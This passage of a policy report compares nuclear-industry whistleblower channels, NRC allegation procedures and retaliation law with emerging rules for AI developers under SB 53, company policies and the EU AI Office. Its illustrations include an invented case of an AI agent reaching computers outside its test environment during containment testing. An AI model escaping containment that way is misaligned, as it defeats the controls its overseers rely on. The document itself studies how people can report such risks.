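The NRC may release general reports of security investigations after a plant has fixed the weakness. An AI regulator could publish similar reports once the company had strengthened the model's safeguards or canceled its release. If the company had already published the weights, however, it couldn't fix the copies people had downloaded. The regulator would then have to decide whether a warning would help the public prepare more than it would help attackers find the capability.

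## Setting up a reporting channel inside the company

Most people who find a problem at work seem to tell the company first. In 2021, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had tried to report internally before going to the agency, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI developers. But the people who run an internal channel work for the company, and much of the NRC's advice on such channels is meant to compensate for that lack of independence.

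### How an employee concerns program works

Workers at a nuclear plant normally take a problem to their manager or enter it in the corrective action program. An employee concerns program is for those who don't want to use either route or who have tried them without success. The NRC's nonbinding 2005 guidance covers how to build one.

*SCWE Best Practices*, an outline by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, says the program should answer to senior management but be independent of the departments involved in a concern. The program also needs enough staff and access to the documents an investigator would want.

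Workers should be able to reach the program in several ways, such as a hotline, a drop box or a visit to its office. The NRC advises companies to think about where they put that office, because workers need to be able to find it but may stay away if colleagues can see them going in. As far as it can, the program should protect the identity of people who use it or let them remain anonymous.

When a concern arrives, the staff have to find out whether the affected equipment can still do its job and whether the company must report the problem to the NRC. The depth and speed of the investigation should depend mainly on the danger. For a serious problem, they should look for the root cause and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

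The agency's staff suggested speaking to the worker when the concern arrives, to make sure program staff have understood it; after the evaluation, to explain what the company proposes to do; and when the case closes. Workers who report anonymously should also have some way to get this feedback. Workers dissatisfied with the result should be able to appeal, for instance through a procedure for differing professional opinions.

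The NRC also wants companies to train managers, because most concerns reach a manager before they reach any program. Managers should learn what the law protects, how to listen, and how to recognize a group that is afraid to speak. They should also learn to notice when a deadline is making them less receptive. Employees should learn to check that the listener has understood them and to follow up later.

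Finally, senior managers can review proposed discipline before it happens, as the executive board at Millstone did. Suppose a technician with five good annual reviews reports a bad weld in March, and in May a supervisor wants to demote them for poor work. Under the guidance, the reviewers would ask whether the technician had done something the law protects, whether the demotion would harm them, whether anyone involved in the decision knew about the report, and whether there is evidence that the report is the reason for it. They would also compare the demotion with the earlier reviews and with how the company had treated others, and ask why the supervisor was in a hurry. Even if the demotion is justified, colleagues may see it as punishment for the report, so the company might postpone it or explain it to them as far as privacy allows.

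The NRC doesn't expect every licensee to do all of this. It accepts that a separate program may be impractical for a company with only a few employees and a very simple management structure, where informal practices may be enough. Some of the statistics it recommends, such as trends in reports to the NRC, exist only for large licensees. The NRC also considers how complex and hazardous the work is, and many small licensees do fairly limited work, such as using a portable gauge that contains radioactive material. But an AI developer with 150 employees could train a very dangerous model, so a regulator shouldn't excuse it because of its headcount alone. Small developers could share an outside office to take reports, which would also keep employees from having to report to someone everyone at the company knows.

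### The channel California requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal reporting channel. In January 2026, LawAI identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to qualify as a large frontier developer, though others probably qualify now. Illinois will require a similar channel from January 2027.

The developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can report good-faith concerns about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The developer must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also inform its officers and directors of the reports and its responses every quarter.

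These deadlines are firmer than the NRC's guidance, which recommends only "timely" feedback. They also make it harder for an executive to suppress a report, since the directors will hear about it within three months. But the legislature did not define "reasonable." LawAI worries that a company could put the process under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom a report might accuse. It also notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report.

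The company might not give other employees access to the channel, though LawAI thinks that California's general whistleblower statute would protect any employee who used it to report a violation of the law. The penalty for a developer that ignores the whistleblower rules is also small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, about what a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in every minute.

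### What the developers have published

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much fuller one. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and handles them quite differently.

When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional violation of safety policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the report to an investigator, and normally provides an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them.

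When OpenAI receives an AI safety concern, such as a weak safeguard or a gap in testing, its Compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may conclude that this is the case, or they may take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadlines specifically for it, but Compliance will tell anyone who reported anonymously when the review is over.

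OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the difference, because whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgment, and an investigator skilled at detecting embezzlement may have little to add. But the engineer in the earlier example, who saw that agents under test might reach external computers, would probably have got the less formal process, even though a report of a padded expense claim would have gone to an investigator.

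| | NRC guidance | SB 53 | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the channel | People independent of the departments involved | Not specified | Compliance |
| Who may use it | Employees and contractors | Covered employees | All staff, including contractors |
| Updates | Timely, including for anonymous reports | Monthly | Within 30 days for misconduct; no date for safety concerns |
| Appeal | Suggested | None | None mentioned |
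| Reports to the top | Regular reports to senior management | Quarterly, to officers and directors | No regular reports mentioned |
| Review of proposed discipline | Suggested | None | None mentioned |

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations the nonprofit had made about the old one, and called it the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. It also noted that the policy leaves out SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but an employee reading the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

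Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's document on managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic handled other violations under policies it had not published. Employees can report anonymously through software from an outside vendor, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they are about the officer. That exception is sensible, but any report that the policy isn't working is in some sense about the officer responsible for it. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, employees can also use an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

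The other three large US developers had published much less by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, found that Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own, although Google's code of conduct lists channels for concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta had a whistleblower policy but hadn't made it public. The company was also writing a procedure that would send all reports about AI risks to its Chief AI Officer, among others. That looks like a mistake, since many serious reports would presumably be about that officer's decisions. xAI had no public policy, but had said that its employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

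### Two ratings

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get developers to publish their policies. It rates companies on how much they disclose and deliberately leaves out the quality of the policy. A company is at Level 0 if it discloses only that it has a policy, at Level 1 if it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 if it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how many people complained of retaliation. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not. None had reached Level 2. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

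The Future of Life Institute tries to measure the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies by scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them drawn from international standards for whistleblowing systems. It gives zero where it finds no information. The items cover channels, protections, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The 2025 scores below come from an earlier edition, *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which gave the international standard itself only 8.35.

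| Developer | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the scores rose a lot, but it's hard to say how much the channels improved. The institute counts companies' answers to its private survey, so a company can gain points by describing a system it already had. Google DeepMind came second in 2026 without a public policy.

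The differences between the top three are also too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it and AIWI had counted it as a strength of the policy's 2024 version. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group averages. If so, full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's.

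No company earned points on oversight for measuring how well its channel works, for outside audits, or for checking for retaliation over the 12 months after a case closes. Anthropic has promised to monitor its channel, so it may score better if it publishes the results. Such publication isn't unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

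A company can also have a good policy and a bad culture. Meta's written policy scored fairly well while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Future of Life Institute treats culture separately, and its idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

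### What "verifiably anonymous" means

The "Right to Warn" letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process. In such a process, the company can't tell who wrote a report, and employees can check this for themselves.

OpenAI has told its staff that it cannot access the technical data that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its hotline. This may well be true, but employees cannot confirm it. The company could help by having an outside firm run the system, publishing the software's code, paying for independent security audits and accepting reports from personal phones. An expert could then check much of the system, but would still have to trust that the software running was the software that had been audited. Employees would also have to avoid company laptops, which may record what they type before it reaches the hotline.

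All of this deals with the traces a computer leaves. Authors can also reveal their identity through what they write, which software cannot prevent.

### An illustration: eight people in a company of 2,000

Suppose that a developer opens an anonymous channel to all 2,000 of its employees, and that someone sends this invented report:

> In last Thursday's containment test, the agent reached a computer outside the test environment in 3 of 200 runs. The release plan doesn't mention this.

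Only eight people saw the result. Even if the software worked perfectly, a manager who knows who they are would have a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the author, compared with 1 in 2,000 for someone guessing at random from the whole staff.

In practice the manager could narrow down which of the eight made the report. If two of them wrote the release plan, they are unlikely to be complaining about it, which leaves six. If the company had opened the channel only to covered employees and two of those six weren't covered, four would remain. If one of the four argued for a delay at last week's meeting, the manager will probably conclude that this person made the report. If the manager is wrong, someone who reported nothing may suffer for it.

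The author and the company can make identification harder or less harmful, but every method has a drawback. The numbers in the table are guesses.

| Countermeasure | What it achieves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The author leaves out the date and the figures | A report of "escapes in some recent tests" might fit 100 people | The investigator has to find the test, and may fail |
| The author waits until more people know | In a month, 60 people may have heard about the result | The company may have released the model by then |
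| An outside intermediary takes the report and asks for all recent containment results | The company doesn't learn which test caused the request | The intermediary needs pay, access to secrets and the author's trust |
| The program examines a few tests at random every month | An inquiry no longer means that someone complained | Staff spend most of that time on tests that worry nobody |
| The company shares test results more widely | The author might hide among 200 people | More people could leak a dangerous finding |
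| Senior managers review any discipline of the eight for a year | Guessing the author becomes less useful to a vengeful manager | Supervisors lose some freedom over seven people who reported nothing |

Much of the advice to whistleblowers amounts to "be vague" or "be patient", perhaps because neither requires anything of the company. Both are poor choices when the danger is urgent. Combining an outside intermediary with random checks would be better, because the person reporting could give all the details at once. The company should also review any disciplinary action against people who saw the reported result, since this still helps after anonymity has failed.

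Anonymity can also weaken an employee's later retaliation claim. Under the nuclear rules, such a claim depends partly on showing that the employer knew about the report, and a company can deny this more easily if the report was unsigned. An intermediary could keep a sealed, dated record of the author's name, which the author could release if they needed to prove they wrote the report.

### How channels fail

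A channel that receives no reports has probably failed, at least in a company with thousands of employees. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. It found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines. AIWI also interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers and found that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on it. These interviews are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews on its campaign page and people who talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful.

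Sometimes a channel receives reports only about minor matters, such as a slow badge reader or a rude colleague. Employees may trust it only with complaints that don't threaten anyone important. To check, the NRC suggests counting how many of the problems that turned out to matter were found by the company's own people, how many by outsiders, and how many only when something broke. If an AI developer keeps learning about serious flaws from customers or accidents while its channel receives minor complaints, its employees either aren't seeing the flaws or aren't reporting them. The innocent explanation is that they raise serious flaws in ordinary meetings, and the company should have records of that.

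Slow closure is easier to see, but the average time to close a case can hide it. Suppose a program receives 40 concerns a month and closes the 30 easiest within a week each. Its average time to close a case is under seven days, but its backlog grows by ten harder cases every month. After half a year the backlog holds 60 cases, some of them six months old, and it probably includes the ones that matter most. The NRC therefore suggests tracking the backlog and the age of concerns. Some hard cases deserve six months, but the company should explain the delay to the person who reported the concern.

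The most public sign that a reporting channel may not be working is an employee who goes to the press. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers observed in the Transformer article that almost all of them had tried an official channel first and failed. A company that finds its test results in a newspaper should therefore first ask whether the source had already reported the problem internally. If so, the company received the warning and didn't deal with it. If the source went straight to the press, they may not have known about the channel or trusted it, although some people simply want publicity.

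Companies can sometimes learn about concerns sooner by asking employees who are leaving. The NRC recommends exit interviews for this reason, along with a way to tell former employees what happened to their concerns. Someone with a new job has less to fear from an old manager. But people leaving an AI developer may still own shares that they can sell only when the company lets them, which may make them less candid.

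## Setting up a government office to receive concerns

Employees need someone outside the company who can investigate a concern when the company's own channel hasn't resolved it, or when they never trusted that channel. Nuclear workers can go to the NRC, which has a detailed procedure for investigating concerns.

### One allegation, from phone call to closing letter

Suppose a mechanic phones an NRC inspector to say that a backup cooling pump is vibrating badly and that a manager closed the mechanic's report without sending anyone to look. The NRC's directive on allegations sets out what should happen next.

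Any NRC employee can take the call, and the agency accepts concerns however minor they are. The inspector can't accept information "off the record" and should ask for a name and phone number, because the agency may have questions later and can't send its findings to an anonymous caller. If the mechanic refuses, the inspector may note the number on the caller ID, but should tell the mechanic and ask whether the agency may use it.

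The inspector should send a written account to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days and should not keep a copy. The coordinator then convenes a review board, normally within 30 days of the call. Its members are a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. In cases of alleged retaliation or deliberate rule-breaking, an investigator and a lawyer should also attend. The board decides how much the pump matters to safety, who will check it and by when. The NRC also aims to write to the mechanic within the same 30 days to restate the concern as it understood it. If the danger is urgent, staff can contact the plant immediately and hold the board meeting afterward.

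The board can send an inspector or ask the company to look into the matter. The NRC prefers to involve the company. But unless the danger is urgent, staff generally don't ask the company to investigate when doing so would reveal who complained, could spoil an investigation, or would send the request to the senior managers the allegation is about. They also consider the views of the person who complained and how well the company has answered earlier requests.

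When the NRC does ask, it expects the company to explain how independent its reviewers were and how they chose the number of people to interview. NRC staff should then check part of the answer themselves, for example by finding the calculation the company relied on or inspecting the pump.

In 2009 the watchdog group POGO objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the company, and wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible. It had a point, since many workers go to the NRC because their company has already ignored them. But a well-run company can inspect a pump the same afternoon it hears of a problem, so the current directive, which lists exceptions to referral, seems a fair compromise.

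The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* gives a goal of six months for resolving a simple technical concern. In 2002 the NRC set more detailed targets for technical allegations that needed no immediate action. It aimed to close 70 percent within 150 days, 90 percent within 180 and all of them within 360. If the evaluation is slow, the person who raised the concern should get an update at least every 180 days.

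At the end, the NRC sends a letter with the facts, its evaluation and its conclusion on each concern. If the pump does vibrate but is still safe, the letter should acknowledge that the mechanic was right about the vibration and explain why it isn't a safety problem, which the mechanic's manager could have done months earlier.

### Protecting the mechanic's name

Only NRC staff who need the mechanic's name should learn it. The agency normally neither confirms nor denies to the company that a particular person has made an allegation, and inspectors write up what they find without mentioning that anyone complained.

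Nuclear inspectors can follow up on a worker's concern without revealing who raised it, partly because they visit the plant anyway. If an inspector checks a pump on a routine round, the manager has little reason to suspect the mechanic who reported it. AI developers have no routine government inspections, so an AI office would need another way to keep its inquiries from exposing the employee, such as regularly requesting test results.

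The NRC may have to disclose the name of someone who raises a concern because of an urgent danger, a court order, a request from Congress or another agency, a hearing, freedom of information law, or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing. It may also stop protecting the person's name if they go public. If a worker alleges retaliation, the NRC has to name them to the employer, because it can't investigate the treatment of an unnamed person. Staff are supposed to explain these limits at the start. A worker who is still reluctant can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, though not for a retaliation complaint.

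### What the procedure depends on

The NRC reports that it received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, each typically containing one to three concerns. This is a small number for an agency that requested 2,606 full-time posts for fiscal year 2027 (NRC, 2026). The review board can call on many of the agency's staff when it needs expertise in pumps, welds or radiation.

Resident inspectors, who work at the plant every day, can often check a claim without a special trip. NRC rules require the plant's owner to give them the same immediate access as its regular employees. If the agency had no technical staff, it would have to rely on the company's account of a reported problem. It would also need permission to inspect the equipment if it had no right of entry.

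The number of reports can be useful information. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that reports from people on site at the Palisades plant in Michigan rose from 3 in 2024 to 8 in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. A single office that received all the reports about AI developers could notice a similar rise at one company, which might go unnoticed if several offices each received two or three.

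Under a 2026 reorganization, the NRC is moving the staff who run its allegations system from a central enforcement office into two other offices. It concedes that this may be less efficient, but expects the staff to work more closely with inspectors and licensing experts.

An AI office could copy most of the NRC's procedure, but 30 days would be too long to wait for the first board meeting, because an employee may learn of a dangerous test result less than three weeks before a model's release. In its directive, the NRC tells staff to evaluate an allegation before any licensing decision the allegation could affect. An AI office could likewise evaluate a concern before the model's release, and hold the first meeting within two working days if the release is less than two months away.

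The office would also have to do more of the checking itself. Many serious AI concerns are about a decision by senior executives, such as releasing a model despite a bad result that only a handful of people may have seen. The NRC would usually not refer such a case back to the company.

### The offices that exist now

No office in the table has everything the NRC's procedure depends on.

| Office | What it may receive | Power to demand evidence | Technical staff | Published count of reports |
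|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Employees' reports of catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53 | Yes | Hiring an AI expert | First report due January 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from developers and the public; developers' summaries of risks from internal use | None under SB 53 | At least one AI policy researcher | None yet |
| Federal testing center at the Commerce Department | Possibly employees' reports, as a federal authority | No; it tests models by agreement | Yes, but few | None |
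| Labor Department | Complaints of retaliation | Not on AI safety | Retaliation investigators | None on AI safety |
| EU AI Office | Reports of violations of the EU's AI Act | Yes | A unit for AI safety | None |

California's attorney general is the main recipient of concerns under SB 53 and can demand documents and testimony. The office is weak on technical knowledge, but Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that it has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite a survey of frontier developers' employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. That unanimity is a bad sign, even though people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually pessimistic.

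According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, to set up two channels. Developers and members of the public can use one to report critical safety incidents, and large developers can use the other to submit confidential summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks from using models internally. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public.

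SB 53's own ban on retaliation covers reports to the attorney general and federal authorities. It doesn't mention the Office of Emergency Services, though an employee might reasonably assume that office is the right place to report a dangerous model. California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who told the office about a violation of law. But an employee who reported a catastrophic risk that involved no violation might have no protection, even though SB 53 could have covered the same report to the attorney general.

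The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, is the most recent study of how California is carrying out SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and on government to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* finds that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. It also lists how to sort information about incidents among the early design choices facing the state a year after the law passed. California has therefore told employees where to send warnings but has not yet built much capacity to check them.

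Hiring for this work is hard because California is competing for a small group of people with the companies it oversees. One of the study's 13 writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

The federal testing center, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the most relevant experience in the US government because it tests frontier models. But it is very small. It can't compel developers to cooperate and depends on their goodwill for access to their models, which gives it a reason not to press an employee's complaint against a developer. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July FRONTIER Act instead gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, without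 authorizing any money or special hiring.

The Labor Department, which would hear retaliation complaints under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, isn't equipped to judge whether a model is dangerous. It has the same limitation in nuclear cases, so when the NRC learns that the department is investigating a nuclear worker's complaint, the NRC gets a copy, enters any safety concern in its own system and contacts the worker. An AI law should similarly require the department to pass on safety concerns. Otherwise, an employee could be reinstated without anyone having examined the model.

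### The European tool

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, has the channel closest to what an employee would want. The channel opened in November 2025 to people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This group is much wider than SB 53's covered employees.

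The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. The NRC can't ask anonymous callers for missing details, a problem the inbox avoids. Other members of the public must use a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves.

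The office can also demand documents from providers and evaluate their models. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a report that a company had ignored an alarming test result would probably describe a violation. In California, whether the same report described a violation might depend on what the company had promised in its framework.

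The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that the EU's directive against retaliation covers reports about the AI Act only from August 2, 2026. For the tool's first eight months, anonymity was therefore the main defense for anyone who used it.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might take their concerns to Europe if their own government lacks expertise. Neither SB 53's ban on retaliation nor the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports to Brussels, so an engineer in San Francisco would take a considerable legal risk by sending an internal report. The engineer could instead send a general description anonymously.

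### How many people an office would need

The number of reports is hard to predict because nothing quite like this office exists, but the nuclear industry offers a starting point. The NRC treats a two-reactor site as having 800 to 1,000 workers, so the 2024 median of three allegations per site suggests three or four reports a year per 1,000 workers.

The estimate below is for a single US office that receives concerns about every frontier developer. All of its assumptions are guesses, except that the nuclear rate informs the second:

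- The developers have 20,000 employees and contractors working on frontier AI.
- Each 1,000 of them send 10 reports a year, about three times the nuclear rate, since AI employees may report more readily.
- Every report takes 20 hours for intake, the board meeting and letters.
- Half of the reports need a technical check, which takes another 150 hours.
- One report in ten also needs a full investigation of 800 hours, in which staff interview employees and repeat tests on the company's computers.
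- One person can do 1,500 hours of casework a year.
- Managers, lawyers and security staff add 30 percent to the headcount.

The office would receive 200 reports a year. Intake would take 4,000 hours, technical checks 15,000 and full investigations 16,000, a total of 35,000 hours. The office would need about 23 people to do this work, or 30 including managers and support staff.

| Reports per 1,000 workers | Reports a year | Staff needed |
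|---|---|---|
| 3.5, close to the nuclear rate | 70 | 11 |
| 10 | 200 | 30 |
| 30 | 600 | 91 |

The hours needed per report are as uncertain as the number of reports, and doubling them would double the staff. Eleven people would probably be too few even at the nuclear rate, because the office would need specialists in biology, computer security and model testing, and cover for each of them when they are away. Still, a single AI expert in the attorney general's office could handle eight or nine reports a year at the average of 175 hours each.

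Thirty people would cost $12 million a year if each cost $400,000, including secure computers and office space. That is well below the $100 million a year that the June draft included for the federal testing center, so money is a smaller obstacle than recruitment, provided Congress passes a law that funds the office.

The office would also need a way to borrow specialists, because reports come in bursts. At the construction site for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, allegations reached 38 in 2021 and had fallen to 4 by 2024. A serious accident at one AI developer could bring in dozens of reports within weeks.

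### One office or several

A single specialist office would make better use of scarce experts and keep companies' secrets in fewer places. Employees would also know where to report concerns. But if that office were incompetent, or too friendly with the companies, employees would have no other office to report to. The NRC acted on Joseph Macktal's gag clause only under pressure from the press and the Senate, and a law that protected only reports to the NRC would not have covered reports to the Senate.

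Having several recipients reduces that danger but creates others. Each office may assume that another is handling the matter, and an employee who chooses the wrong one may lose legal protection. The gap in SB 53 is one example of the second problem. Another is that the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act may not cover reports to state officials. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general to the Act's list of recipients.

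The best arrangement is probably to let employees report to many officials but have one specialist office do the technical work. Similarly, any NRC employee can receive an allegation but must pass it to a coordinator. An AI law could protect reports to any federal or state agency, or to Congress, and require an agency that received one to forward it to the specialist office within five days. The agency that received the report could later ask what happened to it. Employees who distrust the specialist office should be able to stop the agency from forwarding their names.

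States could keep a role too. The NRC has handed responsibility for many smaller users of radioactive material to 39 states. It sends them the concerns it receives about those companies and checks how the states perform. In 2024, reviewers examined 85 of the 182 concerns that 13 states had received, and found that the states had responded promptly and appropriately. California could handle reports about developers based there under a similar arrangement if it had the staff.

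### Advice before reporting

Many AI employees won't know whether a worrying result is serious enough to report, which office to choose or what the law protects. An independent body could advise them before they decide. Charities such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative already arrange free legal and technical advice, but Ganz and Koch argue that employees' ability to report catastrophic risks shouldn't depend on charity. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, a public body, advises employees in confidence and keeps this work separate from its investigations.

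A body that advises employees on their concerns could save the government time. An adviser might tell one employee that a result is normal for models of that size, and help another shorten a ten-page account to a paragraph with a date, a success rate and the name of the internal report. It would also help people who can't afford a lawyer.

The main difficulty is secrecy, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets can cover someone who tells a lawyer but not someone who tells a technical expert at a charity. Lawyers at the advice body should therefore hear the details first and ask outside experts only general questions, unless a law extends the immunity to disclosures to those experts. The government or a levy on all large developers should fund the body, because a company that funded it through donations could threaten to stop.

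Advice should also remain optional, because an employee who learns on Monday that the company will release a dangerous model on Friday may not have time to seek it.

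## Deciding whether an employee was punished for speaking up

Companies almost never tell employees they are losing their jobs for raising a safety concern. They cite a broken rule, a poor review or a reorganization, and sometimes that is the real reason. When the evidence is mixed, the result depends largely on which side has to prove what.

### The two nuclear tracks

A nuclear worker who suffers retaliation can go to two agencies. Under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the Labor Department can order the employer to restore the worker's job and pay. Under 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC can penalize the company but provides no remedy to the worker. The worker can go to both agencies at once, and they reach separate conclusions, which is how a guard at Palisades could win at the Labor Department and lose at the NRC.

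A Section 211 case has up to four stages:

1. The worker files a complaint within 180 days of the dismissal or other harm. The Labor Department notifies the employer and the NRC.
2. The department's workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates. It drops the complaint early if the worker has no facts suggesting that the report played a part, or if the employer already has a very strong answer.
3. Either side can object to OSHA's findings within 30 days and get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge.
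4. The loser can ask the department's Administrative Review Board to look at the decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court.

In the 1990s these stages sometimes took more than five years. Since 2005, a worker who has waited a year without a final decision can start again in a federal district court, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. An appeals court held in *Tamosaitis v. URS* (2015) that workers who seek damages there can have a jury. Walter Tamosaitis was an engineer whose employer took him off a waste treatment project at the Hanford nuclear site in 2010, after he raised concerns about its design. He settled for $4.1 million in August 2015, about five years later, so going to federal court doesn't guarantee a quick result.

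A worker who wins can get reinstatement, back pay, compensation for harm such as emotional distress, and the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses, but not punitive damages. If the administrative law judge sides with the worker, the department must order reinstatement and back pay while the employer appeals. The other damages can be ordered only in the final decision.

Section 211 also separates the employment dispute from the safety problem. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending, and if the worker loses, it may not treat that as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. An AI law should copy both rules, because a researcher can be right about a model and still have been fired for something else.

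### Who has to prove what

The worker must first persuade the judge that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the decision, though not necessarily the main one. The usual civil standard applies, so the worker must show that this is more likely than not. If the worker succeeds, the employer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without the report. This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the standard for a criminal conviction.

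In a hypothetical case, a planner at a reactor tells the NRC on March 1 that the plant has been skipping valve tests. On March 10, security staff find that the planner has emailed maintenance drawings to a personal account, which company policy forbids. The plant manager fires the planner on March 20, after messaging a colleague that the planner has caused enough trouble this month.

The planner should get past the first stage fairly easily, because the manager knew about the report, acted within three weeks and seems to have resented it. The planner doesn't have to prove that the drawings were only an excuse, or that the manager wanted revenge. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which concerned a financial whistleblower law with the same test, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee need not prove retaliatory intent. But the employee's report must have actually contributed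 to the decision. An appeals court threw out Trevor Murray's jury verdict again in 2025 because the trial judge had told jurors that it was enough if his reports "tended to" affect the decision.

The company can't directly prove what the manager would have done with a planner who emailed drawings home but never called the NRC, so its best evidence is how it treated other people. Suppose six employees had emailed drawings home before.

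| Earlier offenders the company fired | What the company would probably have done | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | Fired the planner anyway | Company |
| 4 of 6 | Fired the planner, but with real doubt | Planner |
| 1 of 6 | Given a warning | Planner |

The burden of proof changes the outcome in the middle row. The company has shown that it would probably have fired the planner anyway, which would meet the usual civil standard but not the clear and convincing standard. Real cases are less clear-cut, since no two employees email the same drawings or have the same record.

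If the company wins, it owes the planner nothing, no matter what the manager's message said. Colleagues who hear about the message will still be less inclined to call the NRC.

How the company found the emails could matter too. If its security staff searched the planner's account because of the call to the NRC, the call led to the dismissal, even if any employer would have punished what the search turned up. The Labor Department's review board has accepted this reasoning, but some appeals courts have rejected it. If the company found the emails only after the dismissal, they can't have been the reason for it. They could still reduce what the planner is awarded, because courts often refuse reinstatement and stop back pay from the day the employer discovered serious misconduct.

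Congress made the test favor employees because employers keep the records and usually write the official reason. But an employer will sometimes have to take back someone it had a fair reason to fire. This is a bigger problem for an AI developer than for most employers, since the person may have access to model weights. A developer that writes down its security rules and enforces them equally should still be able to meet the burden of proof. It can also suspend someone's access while continuing to pay them, which protects the weights without punishing the employee much.

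### SB 53 and the federal bill

California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act both use the burden of proof from nuclear whistleblower law. They differ much more in what an employee can win.

| | Section 211 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stop | Labor Department | State court | Labor Department |
| Deadline | 180 days | None of its own; probably three years under general California law | Probably 90 days, the limit in the aviation law whose procedure it borrows |
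| Exit to federal court | After a year without a final decision | None | After 180 days without a final decision |
| Employee's burden | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| Employer's burden | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
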